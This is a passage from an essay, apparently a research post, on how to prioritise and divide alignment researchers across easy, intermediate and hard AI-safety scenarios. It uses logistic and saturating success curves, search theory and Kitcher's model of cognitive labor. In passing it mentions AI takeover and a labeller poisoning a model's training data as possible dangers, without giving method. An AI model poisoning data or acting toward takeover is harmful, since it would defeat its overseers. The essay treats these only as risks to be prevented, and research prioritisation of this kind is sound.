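Coral rounds away a gain of 4 in a million. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise the 15% project's chance of success to 47%, a gain about 80,000 times as large. If failure meant an existential catastrophe, the advice to Mr Topaz would still avert 4 microdooms, which is not negligible compared with the invented researcher's 22.5. But multiplying humanity's odds by five would take far more than one researcher's career. Coral suggests, without much hope, backing a rival project run by somebody who understands security, which would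 mean starting with better odds.

Ben Garfinkel, in *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, a talk for the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the same argument without the mathematics. He divides the possibilities into three:

- In bumper scenarios, humanity is fine whatever anyone does.
- In tightrope scenarios, the outcome depends on what people do.
- In waterfall scenarios, humanity is doomed whatever anyone does.

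Garfinkel recommends that people who work on catastrophic safety risks mostly plan as though they were in a tightrope scenario. He sorts the scenarios by how much protection the world would need, and protection includes safety research, better defences and government constraints on developers. These can partly replace one another, so a technical problem that would create a waterfall scenario in a careless world might create a tightrope scenario in one that can make developers wait.

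He also thinks many protections, such as moderately reliable tests for dangerous behaviour, would reduce the risk even if they fell far short of removing it. That supports a sloping curve over a single step, though it doesn't show that the curve is logistic.

Planning only for the intermediate scenario is simpler, but it can lead to choosing the wrong work. In the invented example, it would favour the first agenda, which does far more good in that scenario, even though the alternative is worth more overall.

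Much of the disagreement among people who accept the logistic picture is about where on the curve humanity starts. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), Yudkowsky sees "no obvious winnable position". Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks humanity is above the bottom of the curve. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the alignment field hardly grows from its size in early 2023 and makes no surprising discoveries.

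At a 10% chance of success, the slope is more than a third of its maximum. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% would value the same progress about 90 times less than someone who put it at 10%. They might also favour different work. Karnofsky notes that people who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to value buying time and finding brilliant researchers, and not much else. If humanity is on the steep part of the curve, ordinary improvements in company security, safety standards and communication with governments are worth having too.

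### Two ways to reach 50%

The value of one more researcher depends on how much they would raise the chance of success in each scenario, averaged over all the scenarios. That average can be very different from how much they would raise it in a single scenario with average odds. An overall chance of success therefore doesn't determine a researcher's value, whether it reflects Yudkowsky's pessimism or Karnofsky's relative optimism.

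Suppose Alice thinks the chance of success is 50% in every scenario. Bob has equal credence in two scenarios, one where success is 99% likely and one where it is 1% likely. Both put the overall chance of success at 50%. A unit of progress is worth 0.25 by Alice's estimate and 0.5 × 0.0099 + 0.5 × 0.0099, or 0.0099, by Bob's. A researcher who adds 0.0001 units of progress therefore averts 25 microdooms by Alice's estimate and about 1 by Bob's.

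As noted earlier, a single p(doom) can't replace the sum, so people can't estimate a researcher's value by looking up the slope at their overall p(doom). Bob would get 0.25 that way and overvalue the researcher by a factor of 25. The error is always an overestimate if the curves are logistic and a researcher makes the same progress in every scenario, because s × (1 − s) is concave and spreading the scenarios apart can only reduce its average.

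Optimists have the same difficulty. In a forum comment, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, puts the chance of success at about 85%, mostly because he expects people to do most of the useful things that anyone can think of. If the chance is 85% in every scenario, a unit of progress is worth 0.13, and there is no reason to look for bad scenarios. But 85% could also come from 70% credence in a scenario where success is certain and 30% in one with even odds. Progress would then be worth 0.075, all of it in the worse scenario, so there would be no reason to work on anything else.

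Learning which scenario is true doesn't necessarily make work more valuable either. If Bob learned that alignment was nearly hopeless, or that it was nearly solved, he would value another researcher the same as before. But if he learned that both scenarios were wrong and the odds were even, he would value one 25 times as much.

### The shape is an assumption

Nobody has measured the success curve for alignment. Measuring it would require many attempts at building advanced AI with different amounts of safety work, and humanity may get only one attempt. Shlegeris introduces the logistic function with "maybe", and Coral says only that there is often such a curve.

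The threshold model gives the S-shaped success curve a natural interpretation. The curve has this shape if people's beliefs about the required work form a bell shape on a logarithmic scale, with most of the probability near a central value. A logistic distribution on that scale produces the logistic curve, and a normal distribution produces a similar one.

The two priors from the previous section aren't bell-shaped, and they lead to different advice. The table compares the value of the same proportional increase in work, such as 1% more, at different chances of success. It assumes the scenarios differ only in how much work they require.

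| Belief about the required work | Value at 1% | Value at 10% | Value at 50% | Value at 90% | Value at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Normal | 0.07 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Log-uniform | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pareto | 1.98 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

With a log-uniform prior, even odds have no special importance. With a Pareto distribution, an additional researcher is most valuable where success is least likely, provided the field has done at least the minimum amount of work that could succeed.

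A bell shape seems more reasonable than either of these within a single scenario. Someone who knew that alignment was about as hard as the Apollo programme would expect the required work to be near Apollo's, and wouldn't spread their belief evenly over several factors of ten. But scenarios can differ in how wide the bell is. If the work required is very uncertain, the bell is wide and the curve is shallow, so a scenario with even odds may still have a small slope.

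Some kinds of safety work don't fit a logistic curve. In the same post, Shlegeris discusses cases where many unlikely things could each cause a disaster. For example, a terrorist could join the people labelling an AI system's training data and poison it. Shlegeris doesn't think this is very likely, but he thinks there may be a hundred equally plausible dangers, and that some people should try to remove them.

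Suppose one such danger has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of everything else. Eliminating the danger helps only if nothing else goes wrong. Doing so therefore raises the chance of success by almost 0.5 percentage points if everything else has a 99% chance of going well, by 0.25 points if that chance is 50%, and by 0.005 points if it is 1%. Work of this kind is worth most in the safest scenarios, whereas the logistic model implies that optimists should focus on scenarios closer to even odds.

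### Progress may be cheaper in some scenarios

Steinhardt liked the argument for even odds but replied in the comments on Shlegeris's post that it doesn't single out 50%. If everyone else were working on scenarios with a 50% chance of doom and nobody on those with 90%, he would probably choose the 90% ones. This crowding effect matters most when dividing a whole field among scenarios.

His other objection applies even to one researcher. He finds it plausible that alignment is more tractable in scenarios with a 10% chance of doom than in those with a 50% chance. If so, and if both are equally neglected, the 10% scenarios are the better target. The argument for even odds is based only on the slope of the curve and leaves out how much progress the researcher can make.

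The strength of this objection depends on how much more progress a researcher can make in the safer scenario. The slope at even odds is 2.8 times the slope at 90%, so the ranking reverses if a researcher can make three times as much progress in the safer scenario, perhaps because today's models already show the faults that matter there. A gap of that size wouldn't be surprising. Reversing the ranking between even odds and 99% would take 25 times as much progress, which is a lot, but the alternative agenda in the invented example wins overall with a smaller advantage. It averts 40 microdooms in the easy scenario, where the first agenda averts 5, so it must make eight times as much progress there. That is enough to win because the easy scenario also has higher credence.

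Steinhardt adds that skills, organisations and many ideas carry over from one scenario to another. That weakens the case for targeting a single scenario.

For these reasons the argument is much more useful for ruling out scenarios than for ranking the ones that remain. A scenario with a 99.9% chance of success or failure isn't worth much work unless progress is unusually easy or the credence very high. But the logistic slopes for scenarios at 30% and 80% are 0.21 and 0.16, and almost any difference in credence or tractability will matter more than that difference in slope.

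### Acting as if alignment were easier

Pessimists who follow this reasoning work on scenarios they consider unlikely. Card players call this "playing to your outs". If only one card can win the hand, the player should play as though it will come, because nothing they do matters otherwise. Applied to alignment, this means assuming that the problem is fairly easy, since humanity is doomed anyway if it isn't.

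The sum supports assuming that alignment is easy exactly when the marginal effect in the hard scenario is close to zero. Some researchers who work on the hard version of the problem deny that it is. One of them compares the two options in the same terms and concludes that the hard scenario is likely enough, and the available plan workable enough, to carry on. On this view, assuming that alignment is easy means retreating into a falsehood.

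The two sides differ over the chance of success in the hard scenario, and the invented effects show why that matters. Take a pessimist with credences of 0.02 in the easy scenario, 0.08 in the intermediate one and 0.90 in the hard one. With effects of 5, 60 and 10 microdooms, a researcher is worth 13.9 microdooms, 9 of which come from the hard scenario, so this pessimist should keep working on the hard problem. But the effect of 10 microdooms assumes a 4% chance of success in the hard scenario. If the chance is only 0.1%, that effect falls to about a quarter of a microdoom and the total falls to 5.1, with 94% coming from the intermediate scenario.

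So the choice depends largely on whether a very hard problem has a 4% or a 0.1% chance of being solved, and nobody can confidently tell which is right. A researcher with a promising plan for the hard scenario has some evidence for the higher figure, while one who has worked on the problem for years without finding such a plan has some evidence for the lower.

In *Death with Dignity* (2022), Yudkowsky objects that people who make one convenient assumption tend to make more. They might assume that alignment is fairly easy, then that the leading company will be careful, then that governments will give the company time. Each assumption seems harmless on its own because the situation looks hopeless without it.

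Suppose each assumption independently has a 20% chance of being true. If all of them are true, the chance of success is 50%. Otherwise it is 1%. A researcher adds the same 0.00024 units of progress as before.

| Convenient assumptions | Chance that all are true | Value from the convenient scenario, in microdooms | Value from the expected scenario, in microdooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12 | 1.9 |
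| 2 | 4% | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.5 | 2.4 |

Making one assumption is well worth it here. A researcher who makes two might as well work on the scenario they expect, and one who makes three loses most of the value of their work. The warning is therefore about arithmetic as well as honesty, because people who condition on a scenario often forget how improbable it was, and doing the calculation helps them keep track.

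Yudkowsky has a further reason to resist moving to easier scenarios. The essay measures people's achievements by how much they change the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, and on that scale the logistic curve is a straight line. Improving the odds from 1,000,000 to 1 against survival to 200,000 to 1 against counts as much as improving them from 5 to 1 against to even. In microdooms, the first change is worth 4 and the second about 333,000. Someone who cares about the chance of survival itself should count in microdooms. The logarithmic scale may still help pessimists judge whether they are making progress, because it shows improvements too small to notice in percentages.

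In 2023, Olah defended a focus on optimistic scenarios without assuming that they were true. When a reader asked how likely Anthropic considered each of its three scenarios, he declined to give an official distribution but said that views within the company averaged out to something close to uniform. He called a roughly 33% chance of a pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying". Even so, the company's research was in some ways more invested in optimistic scenarios, partly because it could easily "grab probability mass" there. His example was work that might raise the chance of things going well from 20% to 30%.

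The 20 to 30% chance in that illustration is on the steep part of a logistic curve, where the outcome is still uncertain. Olah calls this one reason to work on problems of medium difficulty. This fits his picture of safety work as eating marginal probability. In 2023 the field was still near the easy end, so work on fairly optimistic scenarios could have a large effect.

Equal credences alone wouldn't justify the focus. With a credence of one third in each scenario, the first agenda in the invented example is worth 25 microdooms, and the alternative, which does most of its good in the easy scenario, is worth 20. The alternative was worth more earlier only because the easy scenario had a credence of 0.5. Olah's argument depends on progress in the optimistic scenarios taking little effort, as he says it did.

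One reader replied that a 33% chance of a really pessimistic scenario was a lot to accelerate towards, given that Anthropic was also contributing to a race between AI companies. The expected value calculation used to choose research doesn't address this objection, because a decision to build a more powerful system affects every scenario, including those the researchers chose not to work on. Olah made the same distinction, writing that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against the pessimistic scenario, however much research went into the optimistic ones.

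## When dividing researchers by credence is optimal and when it is not

The argument about even odds applies to one person's decision. A funder, or a company with a large safety team, divides many people among the scenarios at once. The obvious method is credence weighting, which divides them in proportion to the credence in each scenario. This ensures that some people work on the hard scenario even if everyone thinks it unlikely, so the field won't look foolish for having ignored it if alignment turns out to be hard.

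This is a fair argument for having somebody on each scenario, but it doesn't show how many people each scenario should get. That depends on how quickly extra people become less useful. Dividing researchers by credence is exactly right for one kind of success curve. For others, it assigns too many or too few people to the likely scenarios, and sometimes it is a mistake to spread people out at all.

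### The allocation problem

Suppose a field has X researchers, and x_i of them work on scenario i. For now, assume that all researchers are equally good and that each person's work helps in only one scenario. The overall chance of success is then

**Σ p_i × f_i(x_i)**

and the problem is to choose numbers x_i that add up to X and make this sum as large as possible.

To see what the best division looks like, imagine moving one person. Write f_i′(x_i) for the slope of the success curve, which is roughly the marginal effect of one more researcher. Someone who leaves a scenario lowers the overall chance of success by about p × f′ for that scenario, and then raises it by p × f′ for the scenario they join. If the two amounts differ, a move in one direction or the other improves the total. At the best division no move helps, so

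**p_i × f_i′(x_i) is equal across all the scenarios that have anyone working on them**

The last researcher to join each scenario adds the same amount to the overall chance of success. A scenario can also have nobody if its first researcher would add no more than that amount.

The condition concerns only what one more person would add to each group. A large group working on the easy scenario might achieve ten times as much as a small group working on the hard one, and one more person could still be worth the same in either.

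If every success curve gets flatter as people join, a planner can find the best division by adding researchers one at a time, each to the scenario where the next person is worth most. *A General Algorithm for the Optimal Distribution of Effort*, a management science paper, describes this technique as well known and extends it to curves that don't always get flatter.

### Why logarithmic returns give credence weighting

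Take 1,000 researchers and the credences from the invented example, which are 0.5 for easy, 0.3 for intermediate and 0.2 for hard. Suppose returns are logarithmic, as they roughly are when nobody knows how much work a problem needs, and that each doubling of the people on a scenario adds the same amount in all three. Then

**f_i(x) = a_i + k × ln x**

and the slope is k/x. The condition requires p_i × k/x_i to be equal everywhere, so x_i must be proportional to p_i. The best division is 500, 300 and 200, which is credence weighting.

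The constants a_i don't affect this answer. The hard scenario may start with a far lower chance of success than the easy one, but it still gets 200 people, because doubling the number of researchers there raises the chance of success by as much as it would in any other scenario.

Cotton-Barratt conjectured, but did not prove, a similar rule for a field with many separate problems, where people know the benefit of solving each problem but not its difficulty. He thought it would be best to work on all of them in parallel, with resources in proportion to the benefits. Suppes (1982), in *Rational Allocation of Resources to Scientific Research*, derived a proportional rule for science budgets from logarithmic returns, which he calls an idealised assumption. His weights are the rates at which different sciences turn money into results, rather than probabilities.

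Suppes also used the rule backwards. In 1966–67 Pakistan spent almost equal amounts on industrial, atomic energy and agricultural research. He inferred that if this division was the best one, the three weights must have been 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. The same inference can't establish what alignment researchers believe about difficulty, because their division across scenarios also depends on how much they think extra people would achieve in each, and it might be a mistake. If 700 people work on the easy scenario, 250 on the intermediate and 50 on the hard, their credences might be 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. They might instead have the example's credences and think that doubling the number of researchers achieves 5.6 times as much in the easy scenario as in the hard one.

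### When a doubling is worth more in one scenario

If a doubling adds different amounts in different scenarios, each scenario has its own k_i, and the best shares are proportional to p_i × k_i. With a log-uniform prior, k_i is 1/w_i, where w_i is the width of the prior on a logarithmic scale, so the shares are proportional to

**p_i / w_i**

Suppose the required work could vary by a factor of 10 in the easy scenario, 100 in the intermediate one and 10,000 in the hard one. On a log scale, the widths of these ranges are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4, and the best division is about 714, 214 and 71 researchers. The hard scenario gets almost two thirds fewer people than under credence weighting, because a doubling covers a smaller part of a wider range. Credence weighting seems likely to err in this direction, giving the hard scenario too many people, since people probably know least about how much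 work that scenario needs.

A more general test uses tractability, which is how much the chance of success rises for a given proportional increase in work. Tractability equals the slope multiplied by x_i, so in the best division, each group's size is proportional to its credence times its tractability. Credence weighting can therefore be right only if, with people divided that way, a 1% increase in every group would raise the chance of success equally in every scenario. On a logistic curve, tractability is highest near even odds and falls on both sides, so credence weighting would put too few people on scenarios near even odds.

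The invented effects of 5, 60 and 10 microdooms fail this test badly. Suppose they describe a field that already has 500 researchers on the easy scenario, 300 on the intermediate and 200 on the hard. Multiplied by the credences, the next researcher's effect is 2.5 microdooms in the easy scenario, 18 in the intermediate and 2 in the hard. Some researchers should move to the intermediate scenario, but not all, because each additional researcher there adds less than the one before. If returns are logarithmic, the best division is about 177, 766 and 57, which makes the next researcher worth about 7 microdooms in any scenario.

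The logarithm applies to all the work done by the deadline, including past work. Suppose the 1,000 researchers will each work for ten more years, and the field has already done 10,000 person-years of work, with 8,000 on the easy scenario, 1,500 on the intermediate and 500 on the hard. Dividing the total of 20,000 person-years by credence would give 10,000 to the easy scenario, 6,000 to the intermediate and 4,000 to the hard. To reach those totals, only 200 of the 1,000 researchers should work on the easy scenario, with 450 on the intermediate and 350 on the hard.

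The other is that the logarithmic formula holds only between the bounds of the prior. If the hard scenario needs the work of at least 300 people, the 200 that credence weighting assigns to it will achieve nothing, and a division of 625, 375 and 0 is better. The formula can never produce this division, because its slope, k/x, grows without limit as x approaches zero. This artefact of the logarithm makes the first person in any scenario look enormously valuable.

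### Other success curves

The table shows the best division of 1,000 researchers for several curves, using the example's credences. In every row except the one with unequal ranges, all three scenarios have the same curve.

| Success curve | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, equal slopes | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Logarithmic, ranges of 10, 100 and 10,000 | 714 | 214 | 71 |
| Square root | 658 | 237 | 105 |
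| Saturating, s = 200 | 428 | 326 | 245 |
| Saturating, s = 500 | 571 | 316 | 113 |
| Saturating, s = 1,000 | 755 | 245 | 0 |
| Linear | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

With square-root returns, it takes four times as many researchers to double the chance of success. The benefit of each additional researcher falls more slowly than with logarithmic returns, so a larger share of them should work on the most likely scenario. The optimal shares are proportional to the squares of the credences, which are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04.

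With linear returns, the thousandth person adds as much as the first, so everyone should go wherever p_i × f_i′ is highest. That is the easy scenario if the slopes are equal, and would be the intermediate one if the slopes were fixed at 5, 60 and 10 microdooms.

The saturating curve is

**f(x) = 1 − e^(−x/s)**

where s is the number of people it takes to reach a 63% chance of success. Every further s people remove 63% of the remaining chance of failure. With s = 200, credence weighting would put so many people on the easy scenario that its chance of failure would be down to 8%. The last of them would have little left to fix, so the best division is more even than the credences. With s = 1,000, the whole field is too small to come close to solving even one scenario. The last person on the easy scenario is still worth more than the first person would be on the hard one, which therefore gets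 nobody.

Under the saturating curve, unlike the logarithm, the best shares also depend on the size of the field, because the condition fixes the difference in size between two groups at s × ln(p_1/p_2), however many people there are. With s = 200, the easy scenario should have 183 more people than the hard one whether the field has 1,000 people or 10,000, and at 10,000 the shares would be nearly equal. With s = 1,000, the field should work only on the easy scenario until it has about 510 people, and nobody should start on the hard one until it has about 1,320. A small field could therefore be right to ignore an unlikely scenario, even if a larger field would be wrong to do so.

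### Searching for a submarine

The saturating curve comes from work on a problem the US Navy faced during the Second World War, which was where to look for submarines with a limited number of ships and aircraft. Bernard Koopman wrote up the Navy's research in 1946, and *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (Koopman, 1953) treats the more general question of how to divide limited effort between two tasks.

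*A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) describes the simplest version. A stationary submarine is in one of two areas, with known probabilities. The searcher follows a random path and detects anything within a certain distance. Because a random path sometimes crosses water already searched, the chance of finding the submarine in an area, if it is there, follows the saturating curve, with s proportional to the size of the area.

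Koopman found that the searcher should ignore an area until its probability per square mile passes a threshold, which depends on how much effort is available. Above the threshold, the effort per square mile should rise with the logarithm of the probability per square mile. So even in the classic theory of searching for something in an unknown place, the best division of effort isn't proportional to the probabilities.

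The best division also depends on how much there is to search in each scenario. Suppose s is 200 in the easy scenario, 500 in the intermediate and 1,000 in the hard. The first 285 researchers should all work on the easy scenario, where the probability is most concentrated. After that, new researchers should be split between the easy and intermediate scenarios. With 1,000 researchers, the best division is about 490 on the easy scenario, 510 on the intermediate and none on the hard. The intermediate scenario gets more researchers than the easy one, despite being less likely, because the easy one is close to saturation. The hard scenario would get its first researcher when the total reaches about 1,050.

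According to Engler, Koopman also showed that a searcher who fails and then divides additional effort in the best way ends up with the same totals as if they had planned all the effort from the start. A growing alignment field therefore doesn't need to know how large it will become, if its success curves are of this kind and its early divisions were sensible.

Several of Koopman's assumptions are doubtful for alignment. Nobody knows the size of the space of possible alignment methods, so s is a guess, whereas a navy knows roughly how large its search area is. A hard alignment problem may also have no solution, whereas enough searching will find a submarine. If the hard scenario has only an even chance of being solvable, its weight drops from 0.2 to 0.1, and with s = 500 its share drops from 113 people to none. The exponential curve also depends on the search being random. *Optimum Distribution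 of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) extended the theory to other curves because the exponential had "definite drawbacks" outside some military uses.

According to *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022), the probabilities of where a submarine might be are always subjective, and there is no true distribution for them to match. Credences about the difficulty of alignment are subjective in the same way, though a navy usually has better evidence for its probabilities.

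### When spreading out is the worst choice

All the curves so far get flatter from the beginning. An S-shaped curve gets steeper first, perhaps because a new line of research needs a critical mass of people before it produces much.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, works out the best division for one such curve. If m is the number of people who would bring a scenario to its highest possible chance of success, which we take here to be 100%, the curve is

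**f(x) = 3(x/m)² − 2(x/m)³**

up to x = m, and it stays flat after that. Suppose m is 1,000, the whole field, and all three scenarios have a credence of one third. Putting everyone on one scenario gives a 33% chance of success. An even spread gives 26%, which is the lowest of any possible division.

The even spread still satisfies the condition that p_i × f_i′ is equal in every scenario. When the curves are getting steeper, this condition can hold at the worst division instead of the best, because any move away from it makes the larger group more productive. Checking only that the last researcher is worth the same in each scenario would not reveal the problem.

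With the example's credences and the same m, dividing researchers by credence gives a 34% chance of success, while putting everyone on the easy scenario gives 50%, the most any division can achieve. But if 300 people are enough to solve any one scenario, an even spread solves all three and is the best choice. The best division therefore depends on how the size of the field compares with the critical mass. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* likewise favors pursuing several research projects at once unless increasing returns outweigh the benefits of diversification, in which case a single project is better.

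It is hard to say whether alignment research has a critical mass. Some work on the hard scenario can be done by one person with a theoretical idea, but turning that idea into a method that works on large models might take hundreds of people. Returns could then be high for the first few theorists, low for the next hundred people and high again after that, a pattern that none of the simple curves would fit.

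### Gamblers and guessers

Credence weighting also resembles a betting rule, which may add to its appeal. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considers a gambler who bets repeatedly and reinvests the winnings. Betting everything on the most favourable outcome gives the highest expected wealth, but the gambler will almost certainly be broke before long. Their money grows fastest in the long run if they maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth after each bet.

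If the bookmaker takes no cut, this means dividing the money in proportion to the probabilities. A gambler with the example's credences should put 50% of their money on easy, 30% on intermediate and 20% on hard, whatever odds the bookmaker offers. Like the constants a_i in the allocation problem, the odds don't affect the split, because they add a constant to the logarithm without changing its slope. Kelly's solution is mathematically identical to the one for logarithmic returns with equal slopes.

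Kelly uses a logarithm for a different reason, which is that the gambler reinvests, so each result multiplies the money available for the next bet. He gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should bet the whole dollar each week on the outcome with the highest expected return.

Alignment is closer to a single bet than to a long series of bets in which each success provides more researchers for the next. The aim is to maximise the chance of succeeding once, so hedging is useful only if it raises that chance. Kelly's result therefore supports dividing researchers by credence only if the chance of success depends logarithmically on the amount of work, and we would need evidence about research to show that it does.

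Psychologists have found that many people divide their guesses in proportion to the probabilities even when they have no reason to, a habit called *probability matching*. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly guesses which of two lights will come on next. One light comes on 70% of the time, in a random order, and many people end up guessing it on about 70% of the trials. They are right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but would be right 70% of the time if they always guessed the more common light.

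With the example's credences, matching would be right 38% of the time, and always guessing "easy" would be right 50% of the time. Guesses have linear returns, because the tenth guess of the same light is worth as much as the first. Adding researchers to the same approach usually has at least slightly diminishing returns, so dividing them by credence isn't automatically the same mistake. But if the only argument for doing so is that the shares should reflect the probabilities, that argument would equally support matching the lights.

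### One person joining an existing field

A single researcher should go wherever p_i × f_i′ is highest, given where everyone else already is. One person doesn't noticeably change the slopes, so they don't have to solve the allocation problem.

Another researcher can be worth most in the scenario that everyone thinks is least likely. Suppose the field has 700 people working on the easy scenario, 250 on the intermediate and 50 on the hard. With logarithmic returns and equal slopes, the value of one more person is proportional to p_i/x_i, the scenario's probability divided by the number of people already working on it. This is 0.5/700 for the easy scenario and 0.2/50 for the hard one, so one more person is worth 5.6 times as much on the hard scenario, even though it is less than half as likely.

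A researcher who divided their own time 50%, 30% and 20% would be doing what psychologists call probability matching. They would add only 38% as much as they would by spending all of it on the hard scenario. Credence weighting may be right for the field's total, but it doesn't follow that each researcher should divide their time that way.

The advantage shrinks as more people work on the hard scenario. The next 117 or so newcomers should all work on it, at which point adding one more person is worth as much there as in the intermediate scenario. Newcomers should then split between those two, and nobody should join the easy scenario until the field has grown from 1,000 people to 1,400. The field is then divided 700, 420 and 280, which matches the credences again. A funder who plans to hire hundreds of people therefore can't apply the 5.6 multiplier to every hire.

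The advice also depends on the curve. The table gives the value of one more researcher in the same field, split into groups of 700, 250 and 50, with the value for the easy scenario set to 1.

| Success curve | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, equal slopes | 1 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Square root | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Saturating, s = 200 | 1 | 5.7 | 10.3 |
| Saturating, s = 500 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
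| Saturating, s = 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| S-shaped, m = 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The crowded easy scenario is the worst choice, or tied for worst, in the first four rows and the best in the last two. "Work on what others neglect" is good advice only if a few people can make progress on the neglected scenario. With the S-shaped curve, 50 people working on the hard scenario are far below the critical mass, so a fifty-first barely helps.

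The figure of 5.6 assumes the newcomer would be equally good at either kind of work. Someone who would get six times as much done on the easy scenario as on the hard one should still choose the easy one. Gaps of that size are quite possible when one job requires new theory and the other requires careful engineering.

### Whether a field can divide itself well

Nobody assigns all alignment researchers to scenarios, so the best division matters mainly if people can reach something close to it on their own. Philosophers of science have studied this problem since Kitcher, who imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. The chemists can use X-ray crystallography or a mixture of guesswork and model-building. They all agree that X-rays are more promising, so, being rational, they all use X-rays. Nobody tries the other method, and they still haven't found the structure.

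The chemists' mistake is to consider which method is more likely to work but not how many people are already using it. If alignment researchers shared the example's credences and each worked on the scenario they thought most likely, they would all work on the easy one.

Kitcher's solution relies on ambition. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A chemist then has a reason to leave a crowded method for a less promising one with fewer competitors. If both methods respond quickly to extra people, chemists who care only about the prize will divide themselves in proportion to the methods' prospects, which is equivalent to credence weighting. Kitcher shows that this division is close to the best one when the two methods' prospects are nearly equal.

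People seeking a prize don't generally divide themselves in the best way, because they choose a group by its average chance of success per person, while the best division depends on how much the last person adds to each group. For instance, with the saturating curve and s = 1,000, 245 people should work on the intermediate scenario, but prize-seekers would all stay on the easy one, where each person's share of the chance of success is 0.32 in a thousand. The first to leave would get only 0.30 in a thousand.

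The problem is worse when solving a scenario takes a critical mass of researchers. Suppose 400 people are enough to solve any one scenario and all 1,000 are working on the easy one. If 400 of them moved to the intermediate scenario together, the chance of success would rise from 50% to 80%. But one person moving alone would add only about 6 microdooms and would give up nearly all hope of the prize. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this problem, since a director who changes methods brings a group along. In alignment, a funder or a new organisation could do the same.

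Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that giving all the credit to whoever is first divides researchers especially efficiently in some situations. The argument assumes, as Romero (2017) explains in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, that the first discovery brings great benefits and the second brings none. If two programmes could both succeed, some of the weaker one's successes would be worthless because the stronger one would have succeeded too. More researchers should therefore join the stronger programme than its success curve alone would suggest, and giving all the credit to the winner encourages this.

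This argument has little force for the choice between difficulty scenarios. Only one scenario can be true, so a solution for the hard scenario never duplicates a solution for the easy one in Strevens's sense. The assumption that a second discovery is worthless also fits alignment poorly. Romero objects that first discoveries are often wrong. When scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies, they succeeded with only 11%. A second team that checks whether an alignment method works could be worth as much as the team that proposed it, since relying on a false solution might be fatal.

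Both Kitcher and Strevens assume that scientists know where their colleagues work and how each project's chance of success depends on the number of people working on it. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) tests these assumptions with a computer simulation. It places 500 simulated scientists at random on a surface where distance represents how hard it is to communicate. Each scientist counts the colleagues within view, then chooses between an easier and a harder project to earn the highest reward for their own contribution.

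When every scientist could see all the others, the results matched Strevens's. With few scientists, all chose the easier project, and as their number grew, more worked on the harder one. When Muldoon and Weisberg halved the distance each scientist could see, to 12 units, most of the 500 chose the easier project. Below 7 units, none chose the harder one. The scientists could see only a few of the people already on the easier project, so they overestimated how much they would add to it.

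Disagreement about the projects did less damage. When the scientists disagreed about how easy each project was, between 1% and 12% of the 500 ended up on the wrong one, nearly always because too many chose the easier project. With only 50 scientists, about 17% wrongly chose the harder project instead.

Alignment researchers may know more about their colleagues than scientists in a large field do, but people outside an AI company often can't see how many of its staff work on each problem. Alignment researchers also disagree more than the simulated researchers did, whose beliefs were correct on average. Published estimates of p(doom) differ too much to all be close to the truth. The simulation therefore gives some reason to worry that too many people will work on the easier scenarios, but it can't show how large the excess would be, because its projects and numbers are invented.

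Kitcher also assumes that everyone can tell whether a method's answer is correct, an assumption that matters a great deal for alignment. If they can, one team's success is enough for the whole community, so it makes sense to support methods that are unlikely to work. Koopman's searcher can also recognise success, because a submarine is easy to identify once found.

AI developers might not recognise which method works. Suppose alignment is hard and a small group has found a method that works, but most people still believe alignment is easy. A developer may then use a cheaper method that would have been enough in the easy scenario, and the group's work will have achieved nothing. Multiplying each credence by u, the chance that developers use a method that works in that scenario, accounts for this. If u is 0.9 in the easy and intermediate scenarios but only 0.3 in the hard one, the best division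 with logarithmic returns changes from 500, 300 and 200 researchers to about 577, 346 and 77. Better evidence about which scenario is true would raise u in the hard scenario, and so increase the number of researchers who should work on it.

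## Work that helps, informs or harms in several scenarios at once

Most alignment work affects more than one scenario, unlike in the allocation problem, where each person's work helped in only one. A tool that finds signs of deception inside a model might prevent a catastrophe if alignment is moderately hard, and would still be a useful extra check if alignment is easy. Some work may help in one scenario and do harm in another. Other work is worth doing mainly because it would show which scenario is true.

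### One row for each agenda

The list of effects Δ_i therefore has to become a table. Write Δ_ij for the change in scenario i's success probability when one more researcher joins agenda j. The value of joining that agenda is

**value of agenda j = Σ p_i × Δ_ij**

where the sum runs over the scenarios, as before. Here are three invented agendas, with effects in microdooms.

| Agenda | Easy (0.5) | Intermediate (0.3) | Hard (0.2) | Value |
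|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving current methods | 10 | 40 | 0 | 17 |
| Methods for harder cases | 5 | 60 | 10 | 22.5 |
| Foundational theory | 0 | 10 | 60 | 15 |

Improving current methods could mean better human feedback or better automated audits. Methods for harder cases could mean using AI systems to help people oversee stronger ones, and foundational theory could mean working out what a safe goal is in the first place. The second row has the effects of the researcher in the earlier examples. (The alternative agenda from the first section, with effects of 40, 10 and 10, isn't part of this comparison.)

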